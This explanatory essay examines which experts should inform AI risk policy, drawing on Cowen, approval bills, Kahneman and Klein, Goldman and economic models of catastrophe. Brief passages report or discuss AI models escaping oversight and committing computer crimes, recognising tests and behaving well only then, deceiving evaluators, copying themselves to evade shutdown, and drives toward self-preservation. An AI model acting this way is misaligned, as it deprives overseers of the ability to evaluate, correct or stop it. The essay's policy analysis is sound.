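# Which Kinds of Expertise Should Inform AI Risk Policy

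## What is the dispute over expertise in AI risk policy about?

AI risk policy consists of the laws, standards and agreements governments use to try to limit the harm that advanced artificial intelligence may do. The possible harms range from large cyberattacks to humanity losing control of AI systems. Officials get conflicting advice from computer scientists, economists, security specialists, lawyers, professional forecasters and campaign groups. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about who knows enough about the technology and its consequences to tell a government what to do.

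In *Second-guess AI 'experts'*, a May 2023 Bloomberg column, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that governments had trusted the wrong experts during the Covid-19 pandemic and were about to repeat the mistake with AI. By his account, the United States botched testing, kept schools closed far too long, vaccinated too slowly and did needless economic damage, and the dominant voice was often that of public-health experts, who were trained to put safety above all else. He quoted Anthony Fauci, the best known of them, as saying "I'm not an economist". Not everyone accepts this account of the pandemic, and a blogger objected in Econlib's *Ryan Bourne's Ironic Mention of Tyler Cowen* that Cowen had himself relied on narrow specialists at the time.

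On AI, Cowen mainly criticized AI researchers, above all Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's models and who had just left Google to speak about the dangers. Cowen did not doubt Hinton's sincerity or skill, but he found no cost-benefit analysis, which would compare a policy's gains and losses with what would happen without it, using a common unit, usually money. He thought a proper analysis would include the cancers AI might cure, the other disasters it might help avert, such as an asteroid strike, and the dangers of pausing while rival nations carried on. It would also consider the history of automation, which has hurt workers in transition and been a major source of material progress.

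Cowen then generalized that experts from other fields often turn out to be more correct than those in the supposedly relevant one. His evidence is thin. His first example is Albert Einstein, who urged President Roosevelt to build nuclear weapons in 1939 but by 1954 thought the world would be better off without them, while most Americans, Cowen says, find the trade-off acceptable. This disagreement doesn't show that some other profession understood the bomb better, and Cowen allows that Einstein may yet prove right. His second example is that national security specialists, who study how destructive acts spread through a society, had not resigned in numbers to raise the alarm about AI. They may have considered the risk and judged it tolerable, but it is just as possible that few of them had looked at it by early 2023.

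Near the end of the column, Cowen concedes that people's views on AI rest mostly on their priors, the beliefs they hold before seeing the evidence. His own are that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that the world has survived technological upheavals before, that nations will always compete, and that intellectuals too easily convince themselves that doom is coming. His opponents, as he describes them, expect AI systems to coordinate easily with one another, see societies as fragile and have more faith in regulation. He admits that the question of who the experts are on which set of priors is more realistic "isn't quite answerable". Economists arguing over the minimum wage can at least cite comparable models and studies, but he saw nothing close to that in the AI debate.

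The admission also weakens Cowen's own case. If nobody is clearly the expert on the beliefs that drive the conclusion, moving the decision from computer scientists to economists may only replace one set of priors with another. He had also been less confident in his own profession four months earlier, when Cowen (2023) wrote in *Economists finally have a good excuse for being wrong* that macroeconomic forecasts have "a disturbing tendency to go wrong".

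There is more evidence now than there was in 2023. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to the US Senate about a summer of incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight and even committed computer crimes (ARI 2026). They concluded that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents are good evidence of how current models can behave. It is much harder to infer from them how probable a disaster is, and estimates still depend heavily on prior beliefs.

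### A law requiring approval before release

As an example of where the dispute arises, suppose a law forbids companies to release an advanced AI model until a government body approves it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, advocated licences for powerful models as early as 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS. Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, later proposed that developers go through a federal safety evaluation before putting advanced models on the market, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

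The newest version is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on 3 December 2026 (press release carried by Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations, independent verification organisations would carry them out, and a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill has not become law. Its two rivals are the FRONTIER Act, which contains no binding federal safety standards, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside the companies.

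Any such law has to say which models count as advanced. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, as summarised in Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, including later substantial modifications. Legislators care about what a model can do, but they use the amount of computing because it is easier to check.

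### Six questions in one decision

A legislator voting on an approval law has to answer six questions, or trust somebody else's answers.

| Question | Kind | Who has most to offer |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Mainly factual | AI researchers, security testers |
| How likely is serious harm? | Mainly factual, with poor data | AI risk specialists, security specialists, forecasters |
| Would approval reduce the harm, given how firms and rival countries react? | Mainly factual | Economists, political scientists, engineers, lawyers |
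| What benefits would approval delay, and who would pay? | Mainly factual | Economists, and the trades and professions that would use the model |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Value judgement | No profession in particular |
| Who has the authority to decide? | Political | Voters and legislatures, with lawyers on what existing law allows |

An expert is a person whose training or track record makes their answers to a particular kind of question more reliable than an informed outsider's. For example, a researcher who can measure how well a model finds flaws in software has expertise about what the model can do, but that measurement doesn't show whether criminals would use the model, how quickly power companies would repair their systems, or what a week without electricity would cost.

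How likely serious harm is depends first on what counts as serious. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of very many deaths or the collapse of essential institutions. Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. AI risk specialists, who mainly study the harm AI may do and how to prevent it, work on both. Legal definitions of catastrophic risk vary. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), compares two state laws with a federal draft. The state laws require that the deaths, injuries or property damage come from a single incident, and the draft does not. Harm that built up over many small incidents could therefore count under the federal draft but not under the state laws. Two advisers who give different probabilities of "catastrophe" may have different events in mind.

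Even when people agree on which event to estimate, its probability is hard to determine. A life insurer knows roughly how many forty-year-olds will die next year because it has records of millions of earlier forty-year-olds. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes. This is deep uncertainty (economists also call it Knightian uncertainty), in which the probabilities themselves are unknown or disputed. An adviser can still give a number, but cannot defend it with past records as the insurer can.

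Whether approval would reduce the harm depends more on how people and institutions respond than on the software. Companies might test more carefully, move work abroad, or keep their strongest models for internal use, where a rule about release would not apply. Rival countries might catch up. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a White House warning that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness with China. Weighing such claims requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's present practice a de facto licensing system, run under a framework that the administration has not released. Hashim and colleagues likewise see the MONITOR Act as formalising what the government already does. Anyone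 estimating the bill's effect at the end of 2026 should therefore compare it with informal licensing, because a comparison with a free market would attribute existing safety benefits and delays to the bill.

Some invented figures show how much turns on these reactions. Let *H* be the size of a possible disaster in money, *p₀* its probability without the law, *p₁* its probability with the law, and *C* the cost of the law, including the benefits it delays. In its simplest form a cost-benefit analysis favours the law if

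(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *H* > *C*.

Suppose a law costing $40 billion would cut the probability of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The reduction in risk is worth $50 billion, so the law passes a cost-benefit test. If some of the dangerous work moves abroad and the probability falls only to 1.9 per cent, the reduction is worth $10 billion and the law fails, although the AI model is as capable as before. If the starting probability was 0.02 per cent, even a law that removed the danger entirely would be worth only $2 billion. AI researchers, economists and security specialists would each supply part of this calculation, and a mistake by any of them would affect the result.

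The total cost *C* does not show who bears it. Delaying a model harms the health of patients waiting for a drug it would have helped to find. Fees and lost months burden a large AI company less than a small competitor. Before he introduced the bill, Schiff (2026) warned in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that regulation should not lock in monopolies. Economists can estimate how such burdens are distributed, but whether a particular distribution is fair is a question of values.

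How much risk is acceptable is a question of values. Cowen imagines someone whose contribution to a technology does three times as much good as harm, and asks how easily that person would sleep, knowing about the cyberattacks and job losses. He asks the same about ratios of 10 to 1 and 1.2 to 1, and finds no objective answer. A legislature is in the same position even if its analysts have done everything right. They can report that a policy leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in exchange for faster medical progress, but their report can't settle whether to accept that risk on behalf of people who may refuse it.

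Authority is a separate question, because a body can make a good decision without having the right to make it. The government's present role rests largely on an executive order of June 2026. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order depends on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it provides the basis for a workable system but regrets that the framework is not mandatory. Congress faces limits too. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, for anyone to download. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate such models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to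 Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the US constitution, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing regime regardless. Lawyers can explain what the law now permits, but whether the president, Congress or the states should hold the power is a political question.

No discipline covers all six questions. Computer science is little help in predicting how China would respond to an American licensing law, and economics has no test for whether a model can deceive its evaluators. Neither field can determine how much danger a country should accept.

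### The main positions

Schiff takes the simplest position, which is to defer to AI researchers. In September 2026 he wrote that AI experts and industry executives were warning of serious threats, that "We must heed their call", and that he was himself "far from an expert". Rep. Whitesides's office likewise put forward a bill in response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The best reason to defer to these people is that they see AI systems first, including systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The reasons against it are that they may understand a system much better than its consequences, and that executives and employees have money and careers at stake in the rules. Schiff's deference is also limited, since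 his essay goes on to discuss employment, the tax code, energy costs and competition with China, and AI researchers have no special training in any of these.

Others would give economists a central place. Policymakers have to weigh a policy's losses against its gains, and economists do this professionally and routinely ask what would have happened without the policy. But their method needs estimates of the probability and size of a harm, and it cannot produce these by itself under deep uncertainty.

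A third group wants to consult experts from many disciplines. Cowen's column supports this view more than its pandemic comparison would suggest. He asks who today is an expert in how different AI systems might check and balance one another, as human institutions do. He answers that the work would require an advanced understanding of social and political science as well as computer science, and he cannot say who is capable of it. Consulting more disciplines makes a minister less likely to miss an important consideration, but it does not settle how to combine the experts' answers when they disagree.

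Others would leave more to the public and its representatives. ARI and its allies partly take this position in their letter, where they ask that government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They argue that the people who understand a product best should not write the rules for it. They would still rely on experts, since they also want independent evaluations of the models. The worry about this position is that voters and most legislators cannot tell whether a technical claim is sound, and may change their views with the latest incident.

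A person can hold more than one of these views, deferring to AI researchers on what a model can do and to an elected legislature on how much risk to accept. The positions clash mainly over how likely serious harm is and whether regulation would reduce it. The data on both questions are poor, so each side falls back on a different default. Cowen starts from the premise that societies adapt, and wants to see the argument that disaster is likely. Many of those who favour approval laws start from the fact that developers have failed to control some of their own systems, so they want a model to be shown to be safe. An approval law adopts this second default by requiring the company to show before release that a model is safe enough. Without such a law, the government would have to show that the model is dangerous.

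## Does knowing how AI works make someone an expert on its risks?

People who build AI systems know things about them that a minister or an economist can't easily work out. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's answers score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line as they would for an ordinary program. As a result, nobody can simply look up a fault and delete it, and a model that did well in training may behave oddly on an untested task. A legislator who thinks AI works like an ordinary program will expect the wrong failures and ask for the wrong safeguards.

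People at AI companies also see new models first and can read internal records of what went wrong in testing. When Hinton began to warn about AI in 2023, the economist Joshua Gans doubted that AI policy should be left to the people who invent AI, but he acknowledged that Hinton had "seen the Google stuff we haven't seen".

This second advantage comes more from access than from training. A competent outsider who saw the same models and incident records could judge them too. Access also goes out of date. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Patrick O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) records in a photograph caption that Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators in September 2026. He had left Google more than three years earlier. The case for deference is therefore strongest for people who work with the newest models now, when the question is what those models do.

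### When experience produces good judgement

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement is often flawed, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose instincts were excellent. They expected to disagree about when long experience makes a person's judgement trustworthy, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they mostly agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before a blood test does. Stock pickers lack reliable cues because the price already reflects any public information that would help them. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler,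 describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Two other findings by Kahneman and Klein matter for AI. Confidence is a poor sign of accuracy, since a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Expertise is also usually "fractionated", meaning that a professional is skilled at some tasks and not at others that look similar. An auditor may be excellent with unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. Neither the professional nor the client can easily tell where the skill stops.

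The conditions give different answers for different questions about AI.

AI researchers get reasonably good feedback on short-term capability forecasts, because they find out within months whether they were right about the next model and can make many such predictions in a career. The environment is less regular than it looks, though, because a new training method can break the pattern a forecaster relied on. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. His earlier forecast had been too slow on the central question of his own field. But Kahneman and Klein also count noticing that a situation fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise, and regardless of how reliable Hinton's next forecast was, his surprise was evidence that something had changed.

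A researcher who tests a model's behaviour sees the result at once and can repeat the test thousands of times. Few experts in any field have better feedback, provided that the model behaves in use as it does in testing. If the model can recognise a test and behave well because of it, the researcher is in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a wicked environment, where feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Developers who train a model until it passes their safety tests run a similar risk, because they may only be teaching it to pass the tests while growing more confident that it is safe.

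It takes years to find out whether a prediction about AI's effect on jobs was right, and wages, regulation, population ageing and the state of the economy also affect jobs during that time. AI researchers get almost no practice at separating these effects in their daily work.

Neither condition holds for extinction, since there are no past cases to learn from. The closest case Kahneman and Klein discuss is long-range political forecasting, where Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the specialists, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. AI researchers' gut feelings about catastrophe therefore deserve little weight, whether they consider it likely or absurd.

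The warnings could still be right, because the two conditions apply to intuition and many claims about extinction are arguments. An engineer can calculate that a bridge of a new design will collapse even if she has never seen one collapse. Similarly, the argument that an AI system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off should be judged by whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows. AI researchers know most about the premises that concern training, but they have no special knowledge of the premises about what companies, armies and governments would do.

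### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's best-known forecast about jobs shows how a technical prediction can lead to a mistaken practical conclusion. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the task better within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in the decade since, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

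Gans, who was at the conference, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise. The advice seemed to follow from the prediction, but it depended on many things outside his expertise.

*AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2025 article by Mousa, describes the obstacles to replacing radiologists with AI. On standard tests, the technology did roughly what Hinton expected. By 2017, the model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and later products outperformed radiologists on tests covering hundreds of diseases. But accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that hadn't supplied the training data, and most models could be used for only one question about one kind of image. American regulators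 held software that works without a doctor to much stricter standards, and malpractice insurers were reluctant to cover it because one faulty program can harm thousands of patients.

Even an AI that read images perfectly would have left radiologists with most of their work. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Faster reading also increased demand for scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, each scan took less time to read, and doctors responded by ordering more. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008.

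Part of Hinton's error nevertheless lay within his own field, because weak performance on unfamiliar scans is a machine learning problem. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he conceded in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated the speed of change, but still thought the direction was right. He may be right, as some hospital managers think the technology is now good enough. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes a claim by Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, that AI could immediately replace "a great deal of radiologists". If Katz is correct, regulation is preserving many of these jobs and Hinton's forecast may come true late. Anyone who had followed his advice in 2016 would still have made the shortage worse, since a radiology residency often lasts five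 or six years.

The radiology case does not show that economists should have been asked instead. Gans, an economist, admits that he found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it. He and his co-authors changed their minds after looking into what radiologists do all day, and their book *Prediction Machines* listed five roles in medical imaging that people would keep, at least for a while. An AI researcher could have made the same inquiries. Gans also takes the survival of radiologists as reassurance about other occupations, which the case does not support. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and few other workers are protected by a rule like that. In content moderation, for example, Mousa notes that machines already make 94 per cent of decisions at Facebook and 98 per cent at Instagram.

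We also can't infer much from the episode about Hinton's warnings of extinction. He overestimated how fast AI would change one profession but, by his own account, underestimated how fast it would approach human intelligence, so he hasn't consistently erred on the side of alarm.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

A minister who hears Hinton and an equally distinguished sceptic disagree can't settle the matter by briefly studying machine learning. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice in this position can ever have good grounds for trusting one expert over another. He thought novices sometimes can, and listed five kinds of evidence they could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and past record.

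Many arguments rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only specialists can check. One example is a claim that a particular training method removes a dangerous tendency rather than merely hiding it. But a patient legislator can follow much of the case for and against extinction risk without specialist knowledge. Where the legislator can't, Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes. If one side answers every objection and the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. For example, a sceptic who says that people can always turn off a misbehaving system should have a reply when asked about a system that has copied itself to other computers. Goldman admits that this test is fragile, because good debaters sound well informed. The legislator may also lack the expertise to tell a real answer from a confident evasion.

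*Agreement* counts only so far as the experts reached their views independently. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let *H* be a hypothesis that expert X believes. X's opinion should move a listener in proportion to

P(X believes *H* | *H* is true) ÷ P(X believes *H* | *H* is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the listener multiplies this by

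P(Y believes *H* | X believes it and *H* is true) ÷ P(Y believes *H* | X believes it and *H* is false).

Suppose X would believe *H* 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. X's belief is then four times as likely if *H* is true, so a listener who started at 10 per cent should move to about 31 per cent. If Y is equally reliable and came to believe *H* independently, their agreement is 16 times as likely if *H* is true, and the listener should move to 64 per cent. If Y adopts whatever X thinks, Y's belief adds no evidence and the listener should stay at 31 per cent. The listener should also stay there if Y copies X only some of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to copy X when X is right than when X is wrong.

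More than 1,300 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but their signatures amount to fewer than 1,300 separate pieces of evidence, because many of them work in the same few buildings, read the same papers and have heard about the same incidents. Still, they aren't merely following one another, and if two teams at rival companies found the same fault in different models, their findings would be nearly independent. Sceptics' views should also count for less when they repeat an eminent colleague's dismissal. A minister would learn more by asking how each adviser reached a view than by counting signatures.

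Credentials show that established experts consider someone competent in their field. Hinton's Turing Award and Nobel Prize recognize his work on neural networks. No comparable body certifies knowledge of AI catastrophe. A fellowship in AI risk shows that other AI risk specialists think well of the holder, which is little help to someone who wonders whether the whole field is mistaken.

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence, since a claim that only experts can assess today may be plain to everyone later. Few people can predict the date of an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether the astronomer was right. Forecasts about AI products and test scores can be checked this way, but forecasts of extinction can't, because each further year of survival is compatible with a risk of a few per cent, and nobody would survive to confirm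 a correct forecast. A record on the checkable questions is still useful, and forecasters outside computer science have one too, but Kahneman and Klein's point about fractionated skill limits how much we can infer from it about their skill at forecasting extinction.

### Money and careers

*Interests* are the easiest of Goldman's tests for an outsider to apply. He cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. This may be partly because companies fund studies of drugs that already look promising. Even so, knowing only who funded a report would have given a reader a fair idea of its conclusions.

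AI company staff who own shares in their employer stand to lose money if regulation delays its products, which gives them a reason to play down danger. They also have reasons to exaggerate it. Calling a model too powerful to release flatters the company that made it, and a licensing system may burden small competitors more than large ones. When OpenAI called for licences in 2023, outsiders could not tell from the proposal alone whether it came from honest worry or the pursuit of commercial advantage. Outside shareholders have the same financial stake but lack the staff's inside knowledge.

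AI risk specialists have interests too. Their grants, posts and standing depend on other people taking the risk seriously. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field than about one person's pay, because a shared bias also makes agreement among experts poor evidence that they are right. If everyone in the field gains from the same conclusion, the tenth colleague who confirms it adds little evidence. He mentions research communities that overstate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to win funding. AI researchers paid to make systems more capable can share a bias in the other direction.

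Both sides have something to gain, so a speaker's interest is a reason to check a claim, not to dismiss it. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more credit. Hinton left a senior job at Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that could slow their own employers. An AI risk specialist who reports that a feared behaviour did not appear in testing deserves similar credit.

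### How well do AI researchers know the arguments about risk?

Deferring to AI researchers on catastrophe makes sense only if they have thought about it. Severin Field (2025) tried to find out how many have in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and just over 9 per cent were AI risk specialists, most of them recruited through a Cambridge fellowship. Participants rated their familiarity with eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

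Many respondents did not know the vocabulary. Of the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because almost any goal is harder to reach after a shutdown. The figure was 58 per cent for "scalable oversight", which means methods by which people could supervise and check AI systems more capable than themselves. Yet 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A person can think a danger exaggerated and still want specialists working on it, so agreement with the first statement does not imply the alarming view.

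Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Of the participants who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to call the risks overstated.

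The same figures would appear if the causation ran the other way. People who already worry about AI may seek out the literature on its dangers and learn the terms, while people who think the worry is silly don't read it. If so, AI risk specialists agree with one another partly because few sceptics choose the career, just as most theology students were believers before they enrolled. Field acknowledges that his recruitment may have strengthened the pattern, since people interested in the subject are more likely to answer a survey about it.

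There are several reasons not to put much weight on unfamiliarity. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim of exaggeration was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Most participants did not know the technical term, but 51 per cent agreed that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, so a test of vocabulary understates what people have considered. The most worried participants also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could therefore use Field's reasoning to argue that alarm comes from unfamiliarity with engineering, with about equally good evidence.

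Field also ran a small experiment that bears on the question more directly. He randomly assigned each participant to read one of four passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the news article. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect the warnings to have had more effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, which is too short to absorb a research literature, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

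The selection account is plausible, but Field's data do not establish it either, and both processes are probably at work. Both weaken the case for simply deferring to experts. If many AI researchers have never examined the arguments, a poll of them partly measures first impressions. If the people who have examined the arguments mostly believed in the danger beforehand, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A better study would recruit AI researchers with no settled opinion, randomly assign half of them to spend several months studying the best work from both sides, and measure whether their views changed and in which direction.

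## What can economics contribute to AI risk policy?

An AI company's leaders may understand its dangers well and still take more risk than the public would want. Economists study this kind of problem in pollution, banking and defence, and can often explain it without assuming that anyone is ignorant or wicked. They also have a method for working out how much a reduction in risk is worth. The explanation holds even if nobody can say how likely a disaster is, but the method does not.

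### Why companies and governments spend too little on safety

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) is a lecture by Andrew Leigh, a Labor politician and former economics professor, on why societies do so little to prevent their own destruction. Leigh treats the chance of extinction as rising with the stock of dangerous capability and falling with the stock of defensive capacity. Dangerous capability includes more powerful and independent models, better tools for cyberattack and faster AI-assisted research. Defensive capacity includes research on making AI systems do what people want, tests before release, monitoring, and institutions willing to slow a release when something looks wrong. A government can therefore reduce the risk by restraining dangerous capability or by building up defensive capacity. A country could innovate quickly and still become safer if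 enough of the innovation went into defence.

Markets tend to reward AI companies for taking more risk than is good for society. A company keeps much of the profit from a stronger model but bears little of the harm the model could do. The rest of the harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a company $20 billion and benefit its customers by another $10 billion, but carry a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the release is a bad bargain for society. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, even if the courts hold it liable for all the damage. Its expected loss is therefore only $5 billion, well below the $20 billion it would earn.

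Companies have some reason to invest in safety, since customers avoid unreliable products. That reason is strongest for small, frequent failures that customers notice and weakest for a rare disaster. Leigh adds that future generations, if their welfare counts, have the most at stake in humanity's survival but can't vote, sue or buy insurance.

Governments face a similar problem with one another, because protection from extinction is a global public good: every country benefits from it, whether or not it helps pay. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point over ten years. On their cautious assumptions, that cut is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the country would not pay for the measure alone, but the measure would be worthwhile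 for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Free-riding does more damage when a country pursues safety by limiting AI development than when it does so through research. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that other countries could rely on American safety research without contributing to it. That may be unfair, but it still leaves the world safer. She warns that if the United States instead limits its own AI development, countries that badly want the economic benefits may respond by taking more risks, which would cancel some or all of the gain in safety.

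Charles Jones, a Stanford economist quoted in Gilson (2026), describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Each company reasons that it should stay in the race because the others will continue regardless and it may be more careful than they are. This reasoning is sound only if one company's restraint makes little difference. A company with a long lead could slow down and remain ahead, so its managers have less excuse for not slowing down.

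Racing also gives the boldest company too much influence. If ten companies could each release a dangerous system, the one with the lowest estimate of the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Shulman and Thornley call this a winner's curse. Even if the ten estimates are accurate on average, the risk to everybody else depends on the company that most underestimates the danger.

The free-rider argument can't fully explain why a large country spends so little on safety. If a safety measure is worth more to Americans than it costs, the United States has reason to fund it even if nobody else contributes. Leigh offers political explanations for this shortfall. A government that prevents a disaster has no visible result to point to, and an individual voter gains almost nothing by studying remote dangers. Officials may also underestimate the risk because they have so little data on it.

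*A* and *D* are hard to separate in practice. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or criminals exploit them, and Leigh concedes that in biology the same modelling can improve both vaccines and pathogens. Lashkari observes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to say what counts as safety spending.

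The overlap complicates the usual economic remedy of taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. Gilson reports Jones's idea of taxing GPUs, the chips on which AI models run, to fund safety research. The tax would discourage dangerous capability, but it would also make safety testing more expensive. A hospital using AI to read X-rays would pay the same rate as a company training a model that could help design a virus. A better-aimed tax would require an estimate of the expected harm from each use, which nobody has.

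### When is it better to wait?

An approval law delays new models, so it matters whether delay makes people safer. According to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in 2024 that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are irreversible.

Delaying a technology can be worthwhile when the harm it might do is irreversible. Suppose a technology is worth $100 billion if it is safe, but has a 10 per cent chance of doing $500 billion of damage that nobody can undo. Adopting it at once has an expected value of $40 billion. If waiting a year would lose $10 billion of the benefits but reveal whether the technology is safe, society would adopt it only if it was safe, and the expected value would rise to $81 billion. Now suppose that people could withdraw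 a harmful technology after only $20 billion of damage. Adopting at once would then have an expected value of $88 billion, which is more than the $81 billion from waiting.

Waiting helps in this example only because people learn something in the meantime. If the danger shows up only in wide use, people learn nothing about it during a ban, and a limited release would be more informative. An approval law is therefore more useful if the evaluations can detect the dangers that matter.

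Slower technological progress isn't necessarily safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world in which a dangerous technology already exists, so every year carries a chance of catastrophe. Long-run survival depends on the total risk over all years. If a society spends a century at a stage of technology with a 0.1 per cent risk each year, its chance of catastrophe during that stage is about 9.5 per cent. Passing through the stage in half the time reduces the chance to about 4.9 per cent. A society that stayed there permanently would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 5,000 years.

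Growth can also help pay for protection. As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in an existential catastrophe, so they are willing to spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that risk may therefore rise and later fall as a society develops. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have found a similar one in models of pollution.

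These results don't justify developing AI as fast as possible. They apply most clearly when all technologies speed up together, but a race between AI companies may advance *A* well ahead of *D*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well do more for safety than speeding or slowing all research. Some risks also come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each invention carries a one-time risk, inventing it sooner doesn't change that risk, unless haste makes people careless and increases it. A newer version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. Above that rate, faster growth still adds risk, and nobody has shown whether AI development is now above or below it.

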